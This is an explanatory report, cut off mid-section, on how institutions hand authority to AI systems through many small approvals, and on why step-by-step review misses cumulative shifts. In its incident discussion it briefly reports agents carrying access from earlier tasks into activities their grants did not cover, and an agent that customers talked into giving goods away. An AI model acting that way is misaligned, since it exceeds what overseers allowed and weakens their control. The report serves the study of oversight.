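# How institutions hand over authority to an expanding AI system one reasonable approval at a time

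## What it means to transfer authority to an AI system

Organisations that adopt an AI system usually start by giving it a modest job. The system reads applications, scans or invoices and recommends what to do, and an employee decides. If the recommendations prove good, the organisation may let the system carry them out once the employee has agreed, then let it handle routine cases unless somebody objects, and eventually let it act without review. Someone approves each change for a reason. After a few years the system may be making most of the decisions, although no one decided that it should. This can mean that the organisation has lost control or that the system has earned its trust. Telling which requires being precise about what authority the organisation has handed over.

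Authority is the power to settle a given kind of decision, such as who gets a loan or whether software goes live. It applies to particular actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research done jointly by people and AI systems, separates the permission to propose an action from the permissions to execute, approve, stop or reassign it. A system may hold several of these permissions for one kind of decision and none for another, so there is rarely a single answer to how much authority "the AI" has in a company.

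### The right to decide and the control of decisions

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over how the decision turns out, whoever holds the right. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little control of it, and top executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

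The paper attributes the gap between formal and real authority to differences in information. In its model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until somebody studies them, and studying them takes effort. The superior's study succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate's with probability *e*. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, worth *B* to her, whatever the subordinate thinks. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choices suit her. She can refuse, but she would then have to choose without information or do nothing, so she accepts, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

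Ignoring the effort she spends, the superior can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. Raising *E* slightly therefore gains her (1 − α*e*)*B* per unit of added probability. This gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (*e* rises) and as his proposals suit her better (α rises). It is 0.75*B* when α and *e* are both 0.5 but just under 0.10*B* when both are 0.95, so a sensible superior will check less as they rise. If *E* falls from 0.8 to 0.1 while *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the share of cases settled by the subordinate's proposal, (1 − *E*)*e*, rises from 10 percent to about 86 percent, even though the superior's right to decide is unchanged and she has made no mistake.

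Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate also gains real authority when the superior has too many people to supervise, when a decision is urgent, when good performance measures make close monitoring seem unnecessary, and often when several superiors share the job. Anyone who has to approve an AI system's output all day will recognise at least the first two conditions. The paper also distinguishes rubber-stamping from the policy of a superior who knows what she is letting through and steps in only on important matters. Both habits produce a long run of acceptances in the records, so a high agreement rate (the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers accept) cannot by itself show who holds real authority.

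The theory needs some adjustment before it applies to an AI system. The subordinate in the 1997 theory has private interests and works less hard if he expects his boss to overrule him, which gives her a reason to give him the formal right to decide as well. An AI system does not need this incentive. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps the economists' vocabulary of delegation but replaces the self-interested agent with a system whose dispositions may diverge from what its principal specified. The argument about information still holds, because a reviewer who has not studied a case depends on the system that processed it, whether or not that system has interests of its own.

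Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI models that advise managers. A system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep their sign-off. The vendor's training fixes the range of recommendations the system can make. Customers can shift its recommendations within that range by changing its instructions, but they cannot widen the range. Park compared a Meta model before and after such training and found the trained version substantially less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave legitimate grounds for a change. Part of the authority that managers hand to the system therefore goes to the company that trained it.

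### Five rungs from advice to acting alone

In this report, a system's "autonomy level" is how much it does between points of human involvement, a measure engineers have long used to grade machines. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests a single action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the human approves, and at level 6 it carries out the action unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10, it decides and acts without regard to the human.

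A single number for a system's level of automation leaves out a good deal, because the system can do several kinds of work at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets each have its own level. A hospital system might sort scans by urgency with no human involvement while leaving every diagnosis to a doctor. The doctor has full formal authority over the diagnosis, but the system decides which patients she sees first.

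Later authors have found five levels easier to work with. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) condensed the research on supervisory control into five levels. At the first, a human deliberates about a target before any attack, and at the last, a program selects the target and attacks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defined five levels for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The ladder below borrows from both and closely follows the decisions an institution has to approve.

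| Rung | What the system does | What a person does | Nearest levels in Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advise | Offers options or a recommendation | Decides and acts | 2–4 |
| 2. Act after sign-off | Prepares an action and waits | Approves or rejects each action | 5 |
| 3. Act unless vetoed | Announces an action, then proceeds after a delay | May stop it in time | 6 |
| 4. Act with later sampling | Acts at once | Checks some of the finished cases | 7–8 |
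| 5. Act alone | Acts at once | Reviews no cases | 9–10 |

Sharkey's scale has no counterpart to rung 4, which makes sense for weapons because reviewing an attack afterwards can't undo it. Rung 4 is common in offices, and Aghion and Tirole analyse something close to it, which they call "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior may evaluate the result later and stop the activity. Stopping it has its own downsides, so she intervenes only when leaving it alone would be worse. An institution that moves a system from rung 2 to rung 4 therefore accepts that some errors it would have blocked beforehand will go uncorrected, including a few that it finds.

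Feng and colleagues treat a system's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. So when a system moves to a higher level of autonomy, somebody has usually permitted it. An extension is an approved increase in what a system may do, whom it may do it for, or how far it may act without review.

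### Growth without a change of rung

The ladder describes how a person and a system relate over a decision, but not how many decisions there are or how large they are. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force, criticized the older scales for this omission and added two dimensions. A subordinate has more autonomy if the boss can say "Get me to LAX on Monday" and let him choose the flight, hotel and car, which the order used to specify. He also has more if he can commit up to $5,000 of the company's credit without approval, when the limit used to be $100. Either change can be made without altering the approval procedure.

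AI systems often expand in scope by taking on more tasks, more people or more data. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, distinguishes authority, which determines which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, which reflects how independently it carries them out. A purchasing agent that used to buy stationery and now buys steel has gained authority, even if it still needs sign-off for every order.

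Sideways growth also thins review, often without anybody intending it. An insurer might have four claims examiners who together have 160 hours a week. Their AI system proposes settlements for 400 windscreen claims a week, and an examiner must approve every payment, which leaves 24 minutes per claim. The insurer then adds all other vehicle damage, and later the customers of a partner company, until there are 6,000 claims a week. The system is still on rung 2 because the examiners approve every payment, but they now have 96 seconds for each. In the 1997 model's terms, *E* has collapsed through overload. Review can also thin within rung 4, where an office can cut its sample from one case in five to one in fifty without changing rung.

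An institution can also weaken review by shifting the burden of justification onto people who disagree with the system. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces in which a system issues identical recommendations. In one, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations are default assignments, and an employee must justify departing from one. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, made the same distinction. It classed a recommending system as an "assistant" where overriding it was an ordinary part of professional practice, and as a "manager" where the institution expected people to follow it and to explain any departure. Both kinds of system are formally on rung 1.

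### Cumulative authority transfer

These movements can add up to a large total even if each was small. Cumulative authority transfer is the total shift of real authority that a series of extensions produces, whether or not anyone approved the total. The term does not imply that the shift is good or bad. In the economists' model, a superior who knows less than her subordinate does well to accept his proposals, and an institution may be right to rely on a system that decides better than its staff did. The shift also need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar process, "accumulated delegation", in which individually reasonable decisions leave people with formal authority but no effective influence. Its most serious category covers only cases where people also lose every realistic way to regain that influence. The wider worry about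 society as a whole is called gradual disempowerment.

In a single deliberate delegation, by contrast, somebody considers the whole handover at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes in its definition of good delegation the transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority, and clearly stated roles and boundaries. A series of extensions may meet that standard at every step but not overall. The manager who approved windscreen claims answers for those, and the one who added the partner's customers answers for that addition, but it may be nobody's job to answer for the 6,000.

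A cumulative authority transfer can occur even if the system does only what its current permissions allow and has no aims of its own. This differs from a seizure of authority, in which a system takes control that no one granted, for instance by getting round a restriction. An agent can also stretch a real grant too far, which falls between seizure and ordinary delegation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 44 of 695 incidents as overextension of delegated authority. In 28 of them, at the higher levels of autonomy, agents carried access from earlier tasks into later activities that the original grant did not cover. A good log could expose these breaches.

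Two older ideas come closer. The first is function creep, the spread of a technology or a body of data beyond its original purpose. The US Social Security number, for example, was created in the 1930s to record earnings and became a general proof of identity. Function creep often accompanies sideways growth, but it describes a change of purpose, and a system can gain authority without one. An insurer's system could climb from rung 1 to rung 5 while only ever settling windscreen claims.

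The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalisation of deviance" for a process she traced in the years before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. Engineers and managers saw damage to the booster seals that the design did not allow for, but as the shuttle kept coming back safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Extending an AI system's authority one approval at a time resembles this process, in which each decision was compared with the previous one and NASA's formal reviews continued throughout. But people in the shuttle programme persuaded themselves to accept departures from an existing standard, whereas an institution may extend an AI system's authority without breaking any of its rules, because it never set a limit on the total authority the system could hold.

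### Approval in advance, and permissions that never change

Suppose a hospital group's board approves, in one meeting, a three-year plan for a scheduling system. The system will advise in the first year, act after sign-off in the second, and act with a sample of its decisions checked later in the third. This series of extensions is a cumulative authority transfer, and it looks as deliberate as any delegation could be. But how much the board approved depends on what the plan specifies. The plan sets the system's level of authority for each year but not how many bookings each clerk must sign off in the second, so it leaves open how much real authority will move. If the plan also lets any department move up a level after six months of low error rates, the board has approved a rule for generating extensions without stating how much authority they will transfer in total.

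Baum and colleagues argue that people should approve an AI agent's actions in advance by setting rules, limits and escalation conditions, then inspect what happened and revise the rules. They reason that reviewing each small action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and that some harms become visible only in the accumulated pattern. Their requirement is meant for an agent's actions, but it also suits a board's timetable. A board has approved the whole transfer of authority if it considered who would in practice be making the decisions at the end of the three years, and if it later checks whether that is what happened.

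The opposite case is a system that has stayed on rung 2 since it was installed. Its tasks, users and data have not changed, and the rules require a person to approve every action. Over two years the users stop reading what they approve, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without adequate checking. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a human checkpoint can become ceremonial in this way, and that the person approving the actions may then be blamed for outcomes beyond their meaningful control.

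Real authority has plainly moved here, but it is less clear that any extension moved it, since the institution approved nothing new. The case is still better treated as a series with one member, the original move to rung 2, than left out. On this reading, the decline in checking is a delayed effect of that approval, which the 1997 model would lead us to expect once the system proves reliable. An audit of permissions would miss the change because the settings are the same as on the first day. The auditor would have to watch the users at work to learn who was deciding.

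## How every step can pass its test while the total breaks the limit

The arithmetic of a long series of approvals is easiest to follow if we treat authority as a single number, such as the share of some kind of decision that the system settles in practice. A system usually holds several permissions at once, so we will have to drop this simplification later. Let *a*(*t*) be the system's share after approval number *t*, and *a*(0) its share before the first approval.

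A step test compares each extension only with the state just before it. The extension passes if

*a*(*t*) − *a*(*t* − 1) ≤ *e*

where *e* is the largest single increase the institution accepts. A cumulative test compares the present state with the starting point, and the extension passes if

*a*(*t*) − *a*(0) ≤ *B*

where *B* is the largest total increase the institution accepts. (These letters have nothing to do with the *e* and *B* of the economists' model.)

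If *n* steps all pass the step test, they can add up to as much as *n* × *e*. If every step is full size, the total breaks the limit once *n* is larger than *B*/*e*. Smaller steps only delay this, unless they keep shrinking quickly. For example, if each step is half the previous one, the total never reaches twice the first step. But a step test doesn't require the steps to shrink, so without a cap on the number of approvals, it doesn't limit the total.

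Suppose a hospital uses an AI system for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. Under the hospital's rules, each extension of the system's role can move at most 15 percentage points of triage decisions from the nurses to the system. If anybody had asked on the first day, the hospital would also have refused to let the system make more than 50 percent of the decisions, but nobody asked. Over three years, a committee approves six extensions, each after the system has performed well under the previous ones.

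| Approval | Patients added | System's share before → after | Step test (limit 15) | Cumulative test (limit 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injuries | 0 → 15 | 15, passes | 15, passes |
| 2 | Adults with coughs and fevers | 15 → 30 | 15, passes | 30, passes |
| 3 | Back and joint pain | 30 → 45 | 15, passes | 45, passes |
| 4 | Abdominal pain | 45 → 60 | 15, passes | 60, fails |
| 5 | Children | 60 → 75 | 15, passes | 75, fails |
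| 6 | Chest pain | 75 → 90 | 15, passes | 90, fails |

Here *B*/*e* is 50/15, or about 3.3, so the fourth approval takes the total past the limit. The committee followed its rule every time. It may have been right to go past 50, since by the fourth request it had evidence it didn't have on the first day. A cumulative test would have required somebody to propose raising the limit, though the committee could still have raised it.

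Institutions still need a step test alongside a cumulative test. A cumulative test alone would let the hospital go from 0 to 50 percent in one approval, before anyone had seen the system handle even a minor injury. The step test limits how much authority the hospital can hand over in a single mistaken approval.

### A baseline that moves with each approval

The baseline is the earlier state with which a reviewer compares a proposed extension. In a step test, the baseline moves with each approval, so once the committee has approved 60 percent, it compares the next request with 60 percent. A committee member who saw only that the sixth request would add 15 points could not tell it from the first. If the forms gave proportional growth instead, the later requests would look smaller than the earlier ones, because the second approval doubled the system's share and the sixth raised it by only a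 fifth.

Medical statisticians call this problem "biocreep". It arises in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a small margin. Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* that a slightly inferior treatment can pass and then become the standard for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective than the original, although each trial compares a treatment only with the one before it.

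The same article says that biocreep is more likely when the two groups in a trial become more alike. If 10 percent of the patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. The hospital could have a similar problem if it compared the system with nurses who already tend to follow its advice.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the moving baseline in updates to medical AI. They simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. Each version has a sensitivity, the share of sick patients it catches, and a specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable if it is better on one score and at most 5 points worse on the other.

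In one simulation, each update to a program lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. After two updates, both scores were 1.25 points lower than at the start, and after eight they were 5 points lower. Each update was acceptable when compared with the last approved version, so a policy based on that comparison allowed the decline, and the final program was significantly worse on both scores. A series of trade-offs that each improve something can therefore leave an institution worse off in every respect.

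A fixed baseline has a weakness too. In another simulation, the versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing each version with the original program gave the worst results, because the original had become too easy to beat. The policies that controlled the drift in the first simulation compared each version with every previously approved version. At the hospital, a comparison with the first day would catch the growth in the system's share but not the loss of a safeguard added in the second year.

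Reviewers also make mistakes, and a long series of reviews gives them more opportunities to do so. If each test has a 5 percent chance of passing something it should reject, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such error in twenty tests is 64 percent. Statisticians can correct for this, but *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier corrections hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. That is hard to assume for a hospital over three years, because its patients, staff and software change.

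The moving baseline also matters when an AI agent's behaviour shifts within its existing permissions, without any new approval. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent whose use of low-risk tools fell from 72 percent of its actions to 26 percent, while its use of moderately risky ones rose from 20 to 70 percent. Rules that checked each action separately found no violations, but a comparison with a frozen record of the agent's first 50 actions detected the change. The simulation illustrates the point more than it tests it, because the agent had no forbidden tool available and could hardly have broken the rules.

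### Extensions that are harmless apart and risky together

So far the extensions have only added up, but permissions can also interact. Suppose the hospital lets its system correct the notes that staff take at the front desk, for instance by merging duplicate entries and removing symptoms recorded by mistake. A nurse still sees every patient and can notice a bad correction. Suppose instead that the hospital lets the system send home patients whose notes show no urgent symptom. The system then acts on notes that staff wrote. If the hospital grants both permissions, the system can delete a real symptom and then send the patient home because the notes no longer show it, and no one on staff has to check either decision.

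Two permissions might each affect only 5 percent of patients. Together they come to 10 percent, far below the limit of 50, so a test that only adds up the sizes of the extensions would also miss the danger. The reviewer has to examine everything the system may do after the approval.

Accountants and security engineers have long guarded against such combinations. The US standards agency NIST explains the principle of separation of duties with the example of a paycheck: the person who authorises it should not also be able to prepare it. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal proof of the general point. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires two capabilities. A system with only one of them cannot reach that outcome, but a system with both can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this for decades, and presents the proof as a formal treatment for AI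 agents. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make the same point about whole agents, which may be provably safe alone but unsafe in a group.

How often this matters in practice is less clear. Spera found that 42.6 percent of a sample of recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like booking a flight once the price and the visa are settled, so the figure shows that capabilities often work jointly but not that the results are often dangerous. (A provisional patent covers the safety-checking method that the paper proposes.)

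Checking how permissions combine also gets harder as more are granted. The second permission adds one pair to check, and the twentieth adds 19. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A reviewer who looks only at the newest request checks none of these combinations.

The same problem arises when people approve an agent's actions one at a time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, observe that reading a database is harmless, but that reading it and then sending an email outside the company may leak data, even though neither step looks wrong on its own.

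*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people spot such cases. In the main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but in an earlier step the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows. The researchers had 80 volunteers approve or reject similar requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

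Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55.0 percent of the violating requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a complete log approved 32.5 percent, though their median decision took 39 seconds instead of 16. A fourth version of the screen contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined consequence, and approvals of violating requests fell to 24.2 percent. That improvement is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. A third of the violations were also visible in the request itself, so the totals do not measure only how well people connect steps. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 violating requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the fourth version. Access to the history seems to help reviewers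 considerably, but they do not always recognize what the steps add up to.

### Compositional policy violations

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this gap arises in automated workflows where several AI components handle a case one after another. It defines a compositional policy violation as a workflow in which every step satisfies its own policy, but the execution as a whole breaks the policy that governs it. No component has a bug or exceeds its instructions. Checking single steps more accurately would not help, because the evidence exists only in the sequence, so the paper proposes monitoring the whole workflow. The paper distinguishes four types of violation.

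A *cumulative sum violation* is the hospital's problem on a small scale. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and the company's policy allows $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is within the $100 limit, but together they come to $270, and no component keeps a running total. Kurady and colleagues point to a precedent in US banking law, which prohibits splitting up transactions to avoid reporting requirements, so the transactions have to be examined as a series.

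In *threshold laundering*, a component checks the total too early. Despite the name, this can happen without anyone hiding anything. Suppose an insurer's policy is to refer an account to a manager if its losses over the past five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account is routed to automatic quoting. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the account still gets an automatic quote because the check has already run.

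*Authority creep* gives an example in which the components change what the check counts. Another insurance rule sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a more senior person. One application has four: an expired certificate, a mismatch between two addresses, an unclassified earlier loss and a doubtful figure for floor area. One component treats the two addresses as the same property, leaving three exceptions. Another matches the loss to a claim already on file, leaving two. A third classifies the floor area error as within tolerance, leaving one. The routing component therefore does not escalate the application. In effect, the other three components have determined who decides the application, although none of them had the authority to do so.

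Kurady and colleagues count a judgment call as authority creep only if it could reasonably have gone the other way, and they don't count the correction of a plain error. If the two addresses were in fact one property and the loss was a duplicate, there were only two exceptions and the application never needed escalating. So this example is a violation only if at least one of those two matches was a judgment call.

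In *context collapse*, the baseline moves because each summary of a file is compared with the version before it instead of the original. In the paper's invented example, an insurance application contains five facts that together call for a referral. Three components condense the file in turn, each faithfully summarizing the version it receives. "A loss under investigation" becomes "a loss", and other facts drop out because a later form has no place for them. The underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure, carefully reads a file with only one of the five facts left and approves the application. The paper assigns the three summaries illustrative drift scores of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, all within tolerance, but the last summary scores 0.19 when compared with the original. The paper also cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which facts that supply context fell from 25 percent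 of the source to 9 percent after one round of compression.

In the case of the four exceptions, no single component went wrong. The application stops qualifying for escalation when the count falls from three to two, which happens when the second component runs. The three components could run in six orders, and each comes second in two of them. Kurady and colleagues conclude that scheduling determines which component appears to be at fault. Removing one component would not help, because the other two would still bring the count down to two.

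The hospital's fourth approval is no more to blame than the application's second component. It was no larger than the others, and if the committee had dealt with abdominal pain first and minor injuries fourth, the extension to minor injuries would have crossed the line. Cancelling any one of the six approvals would still leave the system with 75 percent of the decisions. But unlike a software component that sees only its own input, the committee could have looked up its first three decisions when it made the fourth. It therefore had a better chance to notice the total then than at the first approval, when it could not have foreseen the next three.

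### From one workflow to years of approvals

The paper's worked cases are all constructed, and each takes place within a single workflow. Kurady and colleagues don't estimate how common such violations are, and they say it is unclear whether the mechanisms apply in other fields such as lending and hiring. There is some evidence of gradual drift in real use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classified 56 of its 695 incidents as cases where an agent's behaviour drifted over repeated interactions. In one, an Anthropic agent ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods until the business went broke. But that case involved no series of formal approvals, so it is weak evidence on whether reviewers miss a total that breaks the limit.

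The logic carries over because it does not depend on how much time passes between steps. Threshold laundering resembles the windscreen claims case, where examiners had enough time for each approval at the start but not once the caseload had grown. Suppose a hospital sends every extension involving high-risk patients to its board. Authority creep could occur if departments reclassified one group of patients after another as lower-risk, each time for a decent reason. Context collapse could occur if every extension request summarised the previous one. A warning that the original trial had left out patients who spoke no English might be gone by the third request.

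Two conditions, a written limit and a record of the starting point, are harder to meet over years than within a workflow. Kurady and colleagues define a violation by reference to a policy for the whole, and the invented hospital never had one, so by that definition it violated nothing. They also note that if a component deletes evidence instead of marking it as resolved, no later check can find the violation. Similarly, a hospital that never recorded how nurses and the system divided the work before the first approval cannot calculate *a*(*t*) − *a*(0).

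The institution could run its check last, when the figures are final. Kurady and colleagues agree that this works for a single quantity. If the insurer had checked the losses just before it issued the quote, it would have found $285,000. But such a check is already a cumulative test, because it has to combine a running total from earlier steps with a rule that belonged to another step. They add that when several quantities become final at different times, no single moment is late enough to catch them all. This seems too strong, since a check after the last of them could cover everything if the record was complete, though the workflow might already have acted on the earlier figures.

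An institution that keeps extending a system's authority can't wait for the last approval to run the cumulative test, because it doesn't know which approval will be the last. When the committee approved the extension to abdominal pain, it did not know that two more requests would follow. If it had waited until the end to check, the system would already have been making 90 percent of the decisions. The institution therefore has to run the test at every approval. At the fourth, this would have required only subtracting 0 from 60 and comparing the result with a limit.

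## Whether reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable result

The invented hospital ended up with a system that made 90 percent of its triage decisions, although it would have refused to go past 50 percent if anyone had asked on the first day. That looks like a failure. But the committee had three years of good results by then, and people are entitled to change their minds. It helps to set out the suspicion that something went wrong as an argument:

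1. The institution has good grounds for each approval, given the state of things at the time.
2. Those grounds compare the extension only with that state.
3. Some costs are spread thinly or arrive late, so they fall outside the comparison.
4. Each approval changes the conditions under which the institution considers the next one.
5. Nobody has the job of approving the total.

Therefore, the institution can reach a state that it would have refused at the start.

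This conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 5 by the arithmetic of step tests. Premises 3 and 4 matter because, if they are true, the final state could be bad as well as unforeseen. They are empirical claims, so they need evidence. Philosophers have argued about premise 1 for more than thirty years, though it looks harmless.

### A railway that nobody voted to close

The economist Alfred Kahn described one version of the problem in a 1966 essay, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway serving Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in all weathers, but on good days travellers preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. The income from bad days was not enough to sustain the service, so the railway withdrew it. Ithaca then had no dependable way in or out in the worst weather.

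Each traveller could choose between a train and a car for one trip, but not whether the town would have a railway. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's general point that if a hundred consumers each choose some option and the market responds with a decision a hundred times as large, they would not necessarily have voted for that large decision. Kahn argued that consumers can lose out because they only ever get to decide narrow questions.

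The travellers didn't account for the value of having a train available on days when they didn't take it, which no ticket charged them for. A hospital's ability to triage patients without its AI system has the same kind of value, which becomes obvious during an outage or when the vendor triples its price. The request to extend the system to patients with back pain will list the nursing hours saved. It probably won't list the hospital's weakened ability to manage without the system, because adding one more group of patients hardly affects that ability.

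Kahn wrote "not necessarily" because the people of Ithaca may have let the trains go even if somebody had shown them the full cost of keeping them. The example shows that a series of small choices can settle a large question without anyone asking it, though the answer may still be right. An institution has an advantage over a crowd of travellers because its board can meet and vote. But where separate managers approve separate extensions, as they did at the insurer that moved from windscreens to all vehicle damage, the institution works much like Kahn's market.

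### One person, full information and a thousand small steps

Poor coordination and missing information don't seem to explain every case. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes one that involves neither. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0, which is off, to 1,000, which is excruciating. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may try them all, and then he either stays where he is or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He can never permanently return to a lower setting.

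At setting 0, he can't feel the difference when he moves up one setting, so he moves up and takes the money. He has the same reason to move at setting 1 and at every setting after it, so he ends up at setting 1,000 with $10 million and in agony, and would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. His preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but the first to the last. This happens even though he is only one person and knew from the beginning what the top setting felt like.

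*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson, 2024) sets out standard choice theory's reply. If all the steps together leave the man worse off, at least one of them must have left him worse off, whether or not he could feel it. Early on, another $10,000 matters more to him than the added pain, and later it matters less. The best place to stop is somewhere in between. Economists find the best level of pollution in the same way.

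To apply the reply to the hospital, suppose that each extension saves $100,000 a year but also makes it harder for the hospital to cope without the system. The first extension does $30,000 worth of this damage a year, the second $60,000, the third $90,000, and so on.

| Extension | Saving | Full cost | Net effect of this step | Net effect of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $30,000 | +$70,000 | +$70,000 |
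| 2 | $100,000 | $60,000 | +$40,000 | +$110,000 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $90,000 | +$10,000 | +$120,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $120,000 | −$20,000 | +$100,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $150,000 | −$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| 6 | $100,000 | $180,000 | −$80,000 | −$30,000 |

The hospital should have stopped after the third extension. But if its reviewers can see only a third of the cost, they estimate that the sixth extension costs $60,000 and approve it with $40,000 to spare. On this account, premise 1 is ambiguous, because the reviewers had good grounds for all six approvals, given what they could see, but the last three were mistakes.

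In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, the philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think any of the steps has to be a mistake. They imagine a man with a mild backache who is offered $100,000, once only, to have an injection that makes the pain worse by an amount he can't detect. Accepting seems plainly reasonable, whatever level of pain he starts from. Choice theory implies that accepting is a mistake if he happens to start from the best stopping point, which is hard to believe.

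They propose instead that a pattern of choices can be irrational even when none of the individual choices is. They compare the self-torturer to somebody writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon never prevents anyone from finishing a book, but a writer who always reads one more article won't finish. The writer has to work on enough afternoons, but doesn't have to work on any particular one. Similarly, the self-torturer wants both to make money and to live more or less free of pain, so he has to stop somewhere in the range of settings where he achieves both, though he doesn't have to stop at any particular setting.

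Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the self-torturer's case is a version of the sorites paradox. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet nobody concludes that the heap is still there once every grain is gone. If the self-torturer's reasoning goes wrong in the same way, his case gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice.

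An institution can leave that dispute open. Both camps agree that the self-torturer has to stop before the end, and neither gives him a way to find the stopping point by looking at one step as he experiences it. According to choice theory, testing each step would work only if reviewers could measure harms too small to notice. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, even perfect measurement of each step would not reveal the problem.

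The dispute does matter for judging a limit set in advance. The philosopher Michael Bratman has argued that the self-torturer should plan a stopping point and keep to it, because if he abandons one plan he will probably abandon the next. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that a man who planned to stop at 25 and stops at 26 has done nothing irrational, provided that 26 is still acceptable. Budolfson doubts that anyone could choose a good stopping point at setting 0, since trying out a pain for a moment doesn't tell you what it is like to live with. So if the hospital had set a limit of 50 percent and then settled at 60, that alone would not show that it had gone wrong. The limit would still have been useful, because a single person can notice that things are getting bad and stop, but a committee that sees one request at a time may need a limit to prompt it to review the overall situation.

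Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer. At each setting he has forgotten the earlier ones, believes that an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He keeps taking the money and ends up in agony, but they judge that his choices were reasonable given what he knew. An institution can end up in the same position even if everyone in it has a good memory. If the committee's members change every year and the request form shows only the current state, each committee chooses as the amnesiac does, and it would be unfair to blame its members. The institution has less of an excuse, because it could have kept a record and assigned someone to read it.

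### How one approval changes the next

In Quinn's puzzle, the man's situation at setting 500 differs from his situation at setting 5 only in how much pain he feels and how much money he has. His choices don't make later choices easier or weaken his ability to stop. Premise 4 is that approvals in an institution do have such effects.

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, gives the most thorough account of how this happens. Volokh says a slippery slope exists when one decision makes a later one materially more likely, even though some supporters of the first would oppose the second. He distinguishes many mechanisms, and at least three apply to approvals of an AI system.

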